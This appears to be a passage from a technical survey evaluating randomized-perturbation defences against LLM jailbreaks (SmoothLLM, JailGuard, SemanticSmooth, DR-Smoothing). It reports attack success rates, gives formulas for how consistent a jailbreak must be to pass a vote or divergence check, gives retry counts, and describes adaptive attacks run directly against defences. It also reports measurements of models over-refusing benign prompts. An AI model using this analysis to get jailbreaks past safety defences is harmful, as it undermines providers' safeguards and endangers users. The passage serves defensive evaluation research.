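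However, the share of characters edited seems to matter as much as the type of edit. JailGuard's random insertions, deletions and replacements each affect only about 0.5% of characters, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran SmoothLLM at 10%. In a 2,000-character template, that means roughly 10 edits for JailGuard and 200 for SmoothLLM. At the higher rate, even random insertions stopped 90.32% of the GPTFuzz attacks.

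Heavier edits worked better against some attacks than others. The same version of SmoothLLM stopped 62.80% of attacks in the Jailbroken group, which target known weaknesses in safety training, and 55.56% of those in the Parameters group, which rely on changing the settings that control how the model generates text. It makes sense that editing the prompt has trouble stopping the Parameters attacks, since they don't depend on its wording.

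Light edits also catch more attacks when they target a template's key sentences. JailGuard's targeted insertion caught 79.15% of all attacks, compared with 70.18% for random insertion. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain came mainly from long, complicated templates. So the instability assumption can hold for templates, but only if the defence edits heavily, rewrites whole sentences or targets the key ones.

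### Requests that the model answers willingly

Zhang and colleagues analysed JailGuard's mistakes and found that most were prompts that its random mixture of three mutators misclassified but that one of those mutators would have classified correctly on its own. If JailGuard could pick the right mutator for each prompt, its accuracy would rise from 86.14% to 95.89%. This is an optimistic upper limit, because picking the right mutator requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

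All three mutators failed on the remaining 4.11%, or 411 of the 10,000 text prompts. The attacks among them were mainly mild requests that the model treated as benign, like the question about smuggling presented as help with a story. The 411 also include benign prompts, so these attacks made up at most about a tenth of the 4,000 attacks in the dataset.

Better perturbations are unlikely to help with these requests, because a model that has no tendency to refuse one wording will probably answer a paraphrase too.

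Such prompts may not be jailbreaks. If the model would also answer a plain version of the question, the fictional setting hasn't bypassed a refusal, and the fault lies in what the developer trained the model to refuse. But the result is the same for the person running the defence, because the user still receives an answer that the researchers judged harmful, and comparing the answers to the variants doesn't reveal it.

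### Benign prompts

JailGuard correctly passed 86.17% of the 6,000 benign prompts and wrongly flagged about 830. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, JailGuard would raise about 138 false alarms for every attack.

Results depend heavily on the choice of perturbation. The next table compares JailGuard's text mutators, with false positive rates calculated from the accuracy and detection rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

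| Perturbation | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 66% | 8% |
| Random insertion | 70% | 11% |
| Random deletion | 75% | 13% |
| Random replacement | 78% | 17% |
| Targeted insertion | 79% | 12% |
| Synonym replacement | 79% | 28% |
| Translation and back | 83% | 21% |
| Targeted replacement | 84% | 19% |
| JailGuard's default mixture | 86% | 14% |

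Perturbations that expose more attacks generally also disturb more benign prompts. Translation was good at breaking templates but flagged one benign prompt in five. Synonym replacement caught 96.84% of TAP's reworded requests but also flagged 28% of benign prompts, so part of its success may come from changing the meaning of whatever it edits, rather than from the requests being unstable.

Some false positives come mainly from the request itself rather than the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues identify open-ended requests, such as the one for group chat names, as the main cause of JailGuard's false positives, and suggest using another model to filter out such requests. That might help, but an attacker could then try to make a jailbreak resemble an open-ended request.

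Comparing answers can avoid some false alarms that looking for suspicious words would raise. Two other defences flagged a benign request for code to display a "fake chatbot" conversation, apparently because of the word "fake". JailGuard let it through. The model interpreted the request correctly and answered its variants in much the same way, so all divergences were between 0.002 and 0.013, below the threshold of 0.02.

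This advantage disappears if the model is unsure whether to refuse. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied how models respond to different phrasings of harmless requests. They took 2,000 prompts from collections designed to provoke unnecessary refusals and generated five paraphrases of each, discarding any that strayed too far from the original meaning. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase.

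Llama 2 refused around 60% of these harmless prompts. Newer models refused far fewer, with rates of 3.81% for GPT-4o mini, 4.66% for Qwen 3 8B and 8.15% for OpenAI's o3. Even these low rates could lead JailGuard to flag harmless prompts, because one refusal among eight answers may be enough. If o3's refusals were spread at random across paraphrases, about half of all sets of eight would contain at least one. If they were concentrated on particular requests, the share would be closer to 8%. The true share is probably between the two, and would be much lower for everyday questions that don't resemble harmful ones.

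Anonto and colleagues measured how scattered the refusals were by comparing each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They combined differences in word representations, predicted probabilities and perplexity into a score, and called a refusal confusing if it scored at least 0.75. The "confusion rate" ranged from 0.40% of refusals for Qwen 3 8B to 50.13% for the larger of two Llama 2 models. For o3 it was 29.70%.

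These percentages do not mean that half of Llama 2's refusals turned into answers after a paraphrase. They also depend heavily on the cut-off: the average score was 0.749 for the larger Llama 2 model and 0.670 for Qwen 3 8B, so a fairly small difference in scores around the cut-off produced a very large difference in rates. The study shows that models can refuse one harmless wording and accept a similar one, but we can't tell from it how often this would trigger a divergence rule.

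Anonto and colleagues also conclude that refusals of low-risk paraphrases are the most contradictory, but they base this on very few cases. In their detailed analysis of one model, Mistral 7B, the confusion rate was 59.4% for low-risk paraphrases that closely followed the original wording (about 32 refusals, judging by the group sizes) and 27.8% for risky-looking ones (about 18). For low-risk paraphrases with less similar wording, the rate was 27.3%, so similarity of wording could explain the difference just as well as risk.

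### Newer models and other attacks

Most of the measurements on attacks come from models released in 2023, so the percentages can't be applied directly to current systems. Zhang and colleagues repeated a small part of their experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, using it to answer variants of 100 attack prompts. Detection improved by 2% to 13%, depending on the mutator. But they had collected these attacks because the prompts worked on GPT-3.5. A stronger model may refuse every variant of an old jailbreak, which JailGuard counts as a detection, so the improvement doesn't show that jailbreaks made for GPT-4o are unstable.

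The 2026 AlcaTRAz experiments covered many more models. Many existing attacks again lost most of their effect when the defence inserted punctuation, though some answers remained highly harmful.

The range of attacks has also grown. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with 19 attack methods, 29 defences (including SmoothLLM) and 14 target models. Some of its attacks encode the harmful request, and others exploit weaker safety training in less widely used languages. Robey and colleagues' main tests covered only four attacks, three of which use suffixes.

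It isn't clear how the instability assumption applies to encoded requests. A few wrong characters might make an encoded message unreadable, and the jailbreak would then fail. But the same edits would also ruin a harmless encoded message, such as a puzzle a user wanted help with, so instability would not distinguish the attack from a benign prompt.

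## How consistent must an attack be to get through?

A jailbreak with about a 55% chance of working on each variant has an even chance of getting past SmoothLLM's majority vote. To have the same chance against JailGuard's divergence rule, it would need about a 92% chance of working on each variant. Both figures assume that the variants succeed or fail independently.

The value of p depends on the prompt, the target model and the perturbation, so one prompt can have several values of p. Role-play templates, for example, tend to have a higher p under scattered typos than under translation.

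### Getting past a vote

With ten variants and a margin of 1/2, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer if at least six of the ten answers are harmful. The number of harmful answers behaves like the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The chance of passing is therefore

pass = Σ C(10, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(10 − i), summed from i = 6 to i = 10,

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to pick i variants out of ten. If p is 0.5, all 1,024 sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, and 386 of them contain at least six heads. That gives a pass probability of 0.38. It is below one half because a tie favours the defender.

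Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. A prompt with a p of 0.1 gets through about once in 6,800 submissions, while one with a p of 0.9 fails about once in 600. Fragile suffixes therefore almost never get through, but a jailbreak doesn't have to be especially consistent to succeed. One that fails on three variants in ten still gets through 85% of the time.

### Getting past a divergence rule

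JailGuard flags a prompt if any two of its eight answers differ too much, and a single refusal among harmful answers is usually different enough. It also flags a prompt if the model refuses every variant. The attacker therefore needs all eight answers to be harmful, which happens with probability p⁸.

| Per-variant success probability (p) | Passes the vote (N = 10) | Passes the divergence rule (N = 8), at most |
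|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00015 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | almost 1 | 0.92 |

The last column is an upper bound because harmful answers can also differ from one another. Suppose seven harmful answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. By JailGuard's formula, an eighth harmful answer would trigger the alarm if its similarity to the others fell below about 0.73.

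Passing the check doesn't complete the attack either, because the target model still has to give a harmful answer to the original prompt.

However, the bound holds only if JailGuard always detects a refusal among harmful answers. If it misses one because the refusal and the harmful answers use words that are too similar, a jailbreak could get through with a probability higher than p⁸.

JailGuard mixes three perturbations, which makes a high p harder to reach. It translates each variant with a probability of 24%, so a prompt that survived every insertion of punctuation or masks, but no translation, would have a p of 0.76. That prompt would pass at most 11% of the time, because the eight variants usually include at least one translation. To pass reliably, a prompt must survive all three perturbations.

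### What an average value of p conceals

For a single prompt, independence is a reasonable assumption because SmoothLLM draws each perturbation separately and JailGuard chooses a mutator separately for each variant. The assumption fails if the variants share a source of randomness. For example, if one call to a language model wrote all eight paraphrases, they might all keep or all drop the same revealing phrase.

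A more common mistake is to put an average p into the formula. Suppose an attacker has 100 prompts with an average p of 0.5. If every prompt has a p of 0.5, about 38 get past the vote, and on average fewer than one gets past the divergence rule. If instead 50 of the prompts always work and 50 never do, the average p is still 0.5, but 50 prompts get past the vote. Up to 50 also get past the divergence rule, which is more than a hundred times as many as in the first case.

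So a low average doesn't rule out a few highly consistent attacks, which are more likely to get past a divergence rule. To estimate the risk, a researcher has to measure p for each prompt and look at the highest values.

### Trying again

Both defences make new random choices each time they receive a prompt. An attacker can therefore resubmit a prompt that failed, hoping for a luckier set of variants. If each attempt passes with probability "pass", the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

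1 − (1 − pass)^k.

When p is 0.5, an attacker has a 38% chance of beating the vote on the first attempt, a 91% chance within five attempts and a 99% chance within ten. The next table shows how many attempts an attacker needs for a 50% chance of beating the vote at least once.

| p | Attempts against the vote | Attempts against the divergence rule, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4,700 | about 69 million |
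| 0.3 | 15 | about 10,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 178 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 |

The divergence rule works much better against moderately stable prompts than against highly stable ones. JailGuard would probably flag a prompt with a p of 0.5 more than a hundred times before letting it through, and an attentive provider would have noticed the account by then. A prompt with a p of 0.9 may get through on the second attempt.

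These figures apply to a prompt whose p we know. Published success rates usually combine many prompts, so we can't tell from them how much retrying would help. When Robey and colleagues tested PAIR against Vicuna, SmoothLLM reduced its success from 82% of requests to 47%. If all the working prompts were equally stable, ten attempts with each would bring the success rate back to almost 82%. If some of them always beat the vote and the rest never did, ten attempts would leave it at 47%. The actual rate after ten attempts is probably between the two, so a test that allows one attempt per prompt likely understates the risk.

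An attacker can also switch to a different prompt after each failure. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 minus the product of the separate failure probabilities. A defence that stops each of twenty different prompts 90% of the time would then have an 88% chance of letting at least one through.

### What the same arithmetic demands of benign prompts

An ordinary question also has to pass the divergence rule. Suppose each of its variants gets the usual answer with probability s, and any other answer differs enough to raise the alarm. With eight variants, the question passes with probability s⁸. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, JailGuard accepted 86.17% of benign prompts, which corresponds to an s of about 0.98.

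Such a defence needs the answers to benign prompts to be extremely stable. If one answer in ten were unusual, the defence would flag more than half of benign prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' example about Antarctica, over 70% of the variants drew the same response. At exactly 70%, the simplified formula gives a 6% chance of passing with eight variants. The actual chance is probably higher, because correct answers that are worded differently often stay below the threshold.

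The 98% figure is also an average. Some open-ended requests get very different answers every time, so many other benign prompts must be more than 98% stable.

To pass the check almost as often as a benign prompt, a jailbreak would need a p of 0.98 and harmful answers that resemble one another. It would then pass about 85% of the time. JailGuard can't reject such a jailbreak without also rejecting many ordinary questions that are equally stable.

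A vote requires less consistency from both benign prompts and attacks. Either can draw four refusals out of ten and still get a real answer.

### SmoothLLM's certificate

Besides measuring success rates, Robey and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. Such a result is often called a certificate because it provides a mathematical guarantee. The formula applies to attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. They assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change.

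Let α be the probability that a single variant doesn't draw a harmful answer, so α = 1 − p. SmoothLLM stops the attack if at least half of the variants draw no harmful answer. The probability of that is

defence success = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to t = N,

with N/2 rounded up if N is odd. This is the vote formula from the defender's side, and it needs no assumption about suffixes. The assumption of k-instability comes in when calculating α.

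The prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM picks M characters to replace. Under k-instability, α is the chance that at least k suffix characters really change:

α = Σ [C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] × B(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

The part in square brackets is the chance that exactly i of the M replaced characters lie in the suffix. It equals the number of ways to choose i positions inside the suffix and the other M − i outside it, divided by the number of ways to choose all M. B(i) is the chance that at least k of those i characters actually change. It is slightly less than 1 because SmoothLLM draws replacements from an alphabet of 100 characters and sometimes picks the one that was already there.

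Robey and colleagues' published formula differs from this one because it mistakenly has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i). It therefore counts the ways to choose i positions from the M replaced characters instead of from the suffix. The proof in the appendix has the same error, which comes from a lemma about random sampling. For their average prompt, the printed probabilities over all possible values of i add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. The error probably didn't affect the paper's charts, which show high success probabilities that the printed formula couldn't have produced.

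We can use the corrected formula to calculate the guarantee for Robey and colleagues' average GCG prompt against Llama 2. The prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If q is 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. The table assumes ten variants.

| k | Chance that one variant stops the attack (α) | Chance that SmoothLLM stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.991 | almost 1 |
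| 8 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.087 | 0.0009 |

If five changes are enough to make a suffix fail, the formula puts the odds that SmoothLLM stops the attack at about ten billion to one. When twelve are needed, the defence succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. Most of this drop happens as k, the number of changes needed, rises from 8 to 11. The number of changes in the suffix is usually close to nine, so a small increase in k within that range makes a variant that usually stops the attack usually fail to stop it, and the vote across variants magnifies the difference.

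Robey and colleagues charted the guarantee for k = 2, 5 and 8. They noted that a more robust attack would require a higher q, but their charts stop at k = 8, just before the guarantee falls steeply at q = 10%. A suffix with k = 12 isn't remarkably robust, since it tolerates changes to only 11 of its 95 characters, or about 12%.

A defender also can't know k for an incoming prompt. The formula gives the chance of stopping an attack when k is known, but the defence doesn't establish that k is low. The formula doesn't directly apply to role-play templates or reworded requests either, because they have no separate suffix.

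### A certificate that allows for exceptions

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the exact threshold with a probability. Under its definition, a suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack works with a probability of at most ε (epsilon) after at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. If k is 6 and ε is 0.05, the attack would fail at least 95% of the time after six or more changes.

This gives a lower bound on α:

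α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k changes in the suffix).

The new certificate counts suffix positions correctly. It treats every replaced character as changed, which makes the bound slightly too high, but the difference is small when k is low. The basic version favours the attacker by assuming that the attack always works when fewer than k characters are changed.

To choose k and ε, the paper uses measurements. Its experiments generated GCG and PAIR prompts for 500 harmful requests, then changed an increasing number of characters. On the versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with seven billion parameters, success fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The curve

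success after i changes ≈ a × e^(−bi) + c

fitted the results well. Here a and b determine how far and how fast success falls, while c is the rate at which it levels off. The shape makes sense if a jailbreak depends on a few critical characters and each random change has some chance of hitting one.

In the paper's main example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve for replaced characters is 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, which drops below 0.05 at six changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and a q of 10%, the paper recommends ten variants. Its formula gives α a lower bound of about 0.93, so even two variants would stop the attack 99.5% of the time. With ten, at most about one attempt in 50,000 would get through.

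That result depends on an accurate estimate of ε. The definition applies to one suffix at a time, but the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose that 95 out of 100 suffixes always fail after six changes and the other five still work whatever is changed. The average success rate after six changes is 5%, so the estimate of ε is 0.05, and the certificate would indicate near-perfect protection against each suffix, even though five of them would get through every time.

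The average may also include prompts that never worked. If the fitted curve holds at zero changes, only about 31% of the GCG prompts succeeded before anyone altered them. The curve gives 4.4% after six changes, which would be about 14% of the prompts that originally worked. A defender should use the 14% figure, because an attacker has little reason to submit a prompt that doesn't work. This difference alone wouldn't ruin the guarantee with ten variants, but it makes ε almost three times as large as the organisation intended.

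PAIR's reworded requests lost their effect more slowly than GCG's suffixes and levelled off at a higher success rate, so they need a higher k or a higher ε. If success levels off at a rate c above the ε that an organisation will accept, no number of changes meets its requirement. The type of change also matters. Success levelled off at 4.3% when a run of consecutive characters was replaced in GCG prompts for Llama 2, and the paper used a k of 10 and an ε of 0.10.

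The formula still holds for a highly consistent attack, but it guarantees very little. If ε is 0.9, the lower bound on α can't exceed 0.1, and with ten variants the certified chance of stopping the attack is at most 0.2%.

The paper assumes that the attacker can't see the defence's random choices or adjust the suffix while SmoothLLM is processing it. A provider can usually ensure this by keeping its random numbers secret. But secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from looking for a robust suffix beforehand, and an ε estimated from ordinary GCG prompts wouldn't apply to that suffix. The paper acknowledges that the fitted values may not carry over to other language models and attacks, and that attacks exploiting particular linguistic structures may not fit its model.

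### Why guarantees for images are stronger

The guarantee for randomized smoothing, the image defence that inspired SmoothLLM, doesn't require the attack to be fragile. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved it for a smoothed version of any image classifier. The smoothed version returns the label that the original classifier most often gives to noisy copies of the image.

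Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R is about 0.64 when σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. An attacker limited to a distance of 1 could change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by eight brightness levels each, out of 255.

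The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. It shows that even the worst possible classifier that would produce the same probabilities would keep its majority label within the radius R. No change smaller than R will succeed, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and searches for the most damaging change.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. More noise also made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. The system estimates p_A and p_B from samples, so each guarantee has a small, known chance of error. According to Robey and colleagues, smoothing defences for images use hundreds or thousands of model calls per input, whereas SmoothLLM typically uses no more than 20.

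Robey and colleagues don't claim that the two methods are directly comparable. They point out that a language model generates text instead of choosing a label, that jailbreaks differ from altered images, and that SmoothLLM replaces characters instead of adding continuous noise. If an attacker can choose any prompt, these differences matter less than the assumptions behind each guarantee.

In Cohen and colleagues' method, the guarantee starts from the original image and covers every altered version within the radius. The closest equivalent for a jailbreak would start from the plain harmful request, which the model refuses, and show that the defended model still refuses every prompt within a certain number of edits of it. SmoothLLM's certificate instead starts from the finished attack and assumes that a certain number of changes will break it.

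Even a theorem of the first kind would need a very large radius to be useful. Cohen and colleagues suggest that smoothing works because large random noise drowns out a small malicious change. But in Robey and colleagues' average GCG prompt, the attacker added 95 characters to a 73-character request, while SmoothLLM changes only 16 characters. PAIR rewrites the whole request. A radius large enough to include such changes would also include many harmless prompts that the model should answer.

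The image theorem guarantees that a label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If the classifier mislabels nearly all the noisy copies of an image, the theorem guarantees that small changes won't correct the mistake. Similarly, when a jailbreak is consistent, the harmful answer wins SmoothLLM's vote. The certificates for SmoothLLM exclude this case by assuming that the prompt is unstable, but the attacker chooses the prompt and may choose a stable one.

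## What happened when attackers knew about the defence?

Most of the defences tested against informed attackers performed poorly. When researchers ran PAIR, which rewords harmful requests, directly against models protected by SmoothLLM, it succeeded on 48–63% of requests to Vicuna and 36–40% of requests to GPT-3.5. With SemanticSmooth, the figures were 28–34% and 20–22%. SmoothLLM withstood one adaptive test, but that test used a stand-in that differed from the real defence in important ways. No published test appears to have used an informed attacker against JailGuard.

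Only the test that SmoothLLM withstood involved a search for prompts that survive perturbation, so the results of the other attacks probably understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

### SmoothLLM's own test

Robey and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as the gold standard for testing a defence, and they tried to adapt GCG to their own defence, SmoothLLM. GCG relies on gradients, which are calculations of how the model's output would change if the suffix changed slightly. SmoothLLM has no gradient because it edits characters at random and then takes a yes-or-no vote, so the paper concludes that GCG can't attack it directly. PAIR doesn't have this limitation, because it needs only the answers that the system returns.

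The researchers therefore looked for a stand-in for SmoothLLM that did have a gradient. They first tried averaging GCG's score over several copies of the prompt with edited characters. This failed because editing characters changes how the model splits text into tokens, so the copies had different numbers of tokens and their gradients differed in size. The final stand-in avoids this problem by replacing whole tokens instead of characters. The researchers searched for suffixes that worked well on average against the stand-in, then tried them on the real SmoothLLM with ten variants.

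These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes, which SmoothLLM nearly always stops. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same experiment and conclusion, so it isn't a second test.

The stand-in probably damaged the suffix much less than the real defence did. According to Ji and colleagues, GCG's default suffix is 20 tokens long, and in Robey and colleagues' prompts for Llama 2 it averaged 95 characters. With q = 10%, the stand-in would replace two of the 20 tokens, while SmoothLLM would change about nine characters of the suffix, scattered across seven or eight tokens. If both used the same q, a suffix chosen because it still worked with two tokens replaced then had to work with about four times as many damaged.

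The stand-in also left the harmful request unchanged, whereas SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt, including about seven characters of the average request. The search therefore never selected for suffixes that still work when the request is damaged.

An adapted attack may fail because no robust suffix exists or because the search missed it. Robey and colleagues' appendix doesn't report how often the new suffixes beat the stand-in, which would help explain a failure. A high rate would mean the stand-in was too unlike SmoothLLM, and a low one that the search was too weak. The appendix also doesn't give a separate search budget for this experiment, although their ordinary GCG runs used 500 steps.

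The test is reasonable evidence that a modest modification of GCG doesn't defeat SmoothLLM, but weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Robey and colleagues called for research into more robust attacks, including ones that carry meaning or allow for randomness during the search.

### PAIR against a defended model

The simplest way to take a defence into account is to run an existing attack, such as PAIR, on the defended system instead of the bare model. PAIR's attacking model then receives only the defended system's answers, and revises its prompts until one gets a harmful answer past the defence. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works. Most papers in this area call this an adaptive attack, though a fully adaptive attacker would do more.

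Three papers report this test for SmoothLLM. Ji and colleagues, who include all four developers of SmoothLLM, used 50 harmful requests and ten variants with 10% of the characters swapped. The other two papers come from a separate group and compare SmoothLLM with new defences they propose. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DR-Smoothing, and *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence that adds noise to the model's internal representation of a prompt.

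The table gives PAIR's success rate without a defence, followed by its success rate against SmoothLLM.

| Target model | Ji and colleagues | Lin and colleagues, DR-Smoothing | Lin and colleagues, internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 76% → 48% | 98% → 60% | 69% → 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% → 36% | 56% → 40% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | not tested | 32% → 28% | 31% → 29% |
| Llama 2 | 16% → 4% | 12% → 8% | 0% → 2% |

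SmoothLLM made very little difference on Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024 and the most recent of the four. On GPT-3.5, about 70% of PAIR's successes survived the defence. We can't learn much from the Llama 2 results because PAIR seldom worked on that model even without the defence. In Ji and colleagues' test, the drop from 16% to 4% is from eight requests to two. The rise from 0% to 2% in the last column is presumably due to chance.

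The two papers by Lin and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM with PAIR prompts made for the undefended model. Running PAIR directly against the defence raised PAIR's success rate in all seven comparisons, but only by two to eight percentage points. On GPT-3.5, for example, it rose from 34% to 40%. Most of PAIR's success against SmoothLLM therefore did not depend on adapting to the defence.

These successes don't prove that the prompts were highly consistent. PAIR can submit many prompts for the same request, so it may get a harmful answer by luck, which is still a problem for the provider. Twenty prompts that each had a p of only 0.3 would have about a 62% chance of beating a ten-variant vote at least once. Researchers would have to resubmit each successful prompt many times to tell luck from consistency, and none of the three papers reports doing this.

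### One paraphrase is easy to beat

Ji and colleagues also tested the single-paraphrase defence that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023. They compared two kinds of attack. In the first, they made jailbreaks for an undefended model, then replayed them after adding a defence. In the second, they ran the attack directly against the defended model. Besides PAIR, they used AutoDAN, which automatically refines handwritten jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rates on Vicuna.

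| Defence | PAIR, replayed | PAIR, run directly | AutoDAN, replayed | AutoDAN, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| Single paraphrase | 36% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| SmoothLLM (swaps) | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| SemanticSmooth | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

A single paraphrase stopped almost two-thirds of PAIR's jailbreaks when they were replayed, but it gave little protection when PAIR ran directly against it. PAIR then succeeded on 70% of requests, compared with 76% with no defence, a difference of three requests out of 50. On GPT-3.5, the paraphrase reduced PAIR's success only from 52% to 42%.

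This is probably because PAIR was now revising its prompts based on the answers to their paraphrased versions. Paraphrasing would break prompts that relied on a particular phrase, but those that relied on their overall framing could survive, so PAIR would come to favour them without being told to.

The gap between replayed and direct attacks can be much larger for defences that don't look for inconsistent answers. Erase-and-check, which deletes parts of a prompt and has a model check what remains for harm, let through 2% of the replayed AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna but 60% of those run directly against the defence.

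### SemanticSmooth did better, at least against familiar attacks

SemanticSmooth, which takes a vote over several rewritten versions of the prompt, roughly halved the success rates of both attacks on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 52% to 20%. The DR-Smoothing paper's results for SemanticSmooth are similar, with PAIR succeeding on 28% of requests to Vicuna, 22% to GPT-3.5 and 16% to Qwen2.5.

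SemanticSmooth had some advantage against PAIR, because the network that chooses its rewritings was trained partly on PAIR's jailbreaks. The network was not trained on AutoDAN's, and AutoDAN succeeded more often against SemanticSmooth on Vicuna (42%) than PAIR did (34%). But AutoDAN was also the stronger attack on undefended Vicuna, so the comparison only suggests that the training helped. Neither paper tested an attack that tried to fool the network into choosing only light changes.

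Ji and colleagues also tested each kind of rewriting separately, with a vote over ten versions each time. These are PAIR's success rates when run directly against Vicuna.

| Rewriting used for all ten versions | PAIR's success rate |
|---|---|
| Summary | 38% |
| Headings and lists | 44% |
| Synonyms | 56% |
| Past tense | 62% |
| Paraphrase | 64% |
| Corrected spelling | 68% |
| Translation into French | 72% |
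| Random mixture of all seven | 58% |

Summaries, which can remove a fictional setting, worked best. Choosing rewritings at random worked much worse than using summaries alone, because a jailbreak that survives translation and spelling correction can get enough votes to succeed. SemanticSmooth learns which rewriting to use, and most of the benefit seems to come from using the stronger rewritings on suspicious prompts.

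However, summarising every prompt isn't practical, because it makes the answers worse. On a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, Vicuna's answers won 87% of the time without a defence, 84% with SemanticSmooth's learned choices and 63% with summaries.

A vote over ten paraphrases let through 64% of PAIR's attacks, compared with 70% for a single paraphrase. The difference should have been larger if each successful prompt worked in only some of its paraphrases, which suggests that many prompts worked in either nearly all of them or hardly any. This evidence is weak, because PAIR had several tries at each defence and a different model wrote the single paraphrases.

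### DR-Smoothing: damage the prompt, then repair it

DR-Smoothing combines the two approaches. It randomly edits characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then has a language model rewrite the damaged text in ordinary language, using one of SemanticSmooth's seven ways, so the target model doesn't have to interpret typos. It then takes a vote on the answers. If most of them comply, the defence returns the model's answer to the original prompt, so an attacker who wins the vote gets an answer that the edits haven't degraded.

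Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the version of DR-Smoothing that learns which rewriting to use. The attack succeeded on 22% of requests to Vicuna, 16% to GPT-3.5, 12% to Qwen2.5 and 2% to Llama 2. These are the lowest rates among the smoothing defences they tested, but the margins are small. All the PAIR percentages in the paper are even numbers, which suggests that they used 50 requests. If so, the six-point advantage over SemanticSmooth on Vicuna is a difference of three requests.

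The researchers left GCG out of this test because DR-Smoothing, like SmoothLLM, has no gradient. They also left out AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines jailbreak strategies, although it was the most successful attack on DR-Smoothing in their ordinary tests. In those tests, prompts that AutoDAN-Turbo made for the undefended models succeeded against DR-Smoothing on 38% of requests to both Vicuna and Qwen2.5, and 31% to GPT-3.5. The "adaptive" test was therefore easier for the defence than the ordinary one.

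The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about votes. If α is the chance that a single variant stops the attack, the defence succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √[ln(1/ε) / (2N)].

With ten variants, the bound guarantees the defence a 95% chance of success only if α is at least 0.89, meaning that the attack works on no more than 11% of the variants. The paper calls this bound tight, but an exact calculation of the vote gives the same 95% chance when the attack works on 30% of them.

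Like SmoothLLM's certificate, the theorem doesn't prove that α is high for any particular attack. The paper links α to the amount of editing by assuming that a jailbreak's chance of failing rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that changes. By definition, this assumption is false for a consistent attack.

### Looking for a single refusal

The second defence by the same group adds noise to the embedding of one token, which is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent that token. It then checks whether the model now refuses, and tries again with different noise if it doesn't. If it finds a refusal before it runs out of attempts, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak and blocks it.

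One refusal is enough for this defence to flag a prompt, as it usually is for JailGuard. But this defence ignores other differences between answers, so a request for group chat names shouldn't be flagged just because the suggestions vary. Lin and colleagues report that it flagged no more than 2% of benign prompts in two standard collections. They also ran attacks directly against it and against RESTA, a version of SmoothLLM that adds noise to embeddings instead of changing characters.

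| Defence | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, Qwen2.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 2 | AutoDAN-Turbo, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 75% | 31% | 60% |
| SmoothLLM | 63% | 29% | 52% | 28% | 49% |
| RESTA | 36% | 24% | 48% | 25% | 46% |
| Search for a refusal | 2% | 4% | 33% | 17% | 30% |

The search stopped nearly all of PAIR's successful attacks, the best result of any defence in these tests, and about half of AutoDAN-Turbo's. Most of AutoDAN-Turbo's successful attacks still worked against SmoothLLM and RESTA on all three models.

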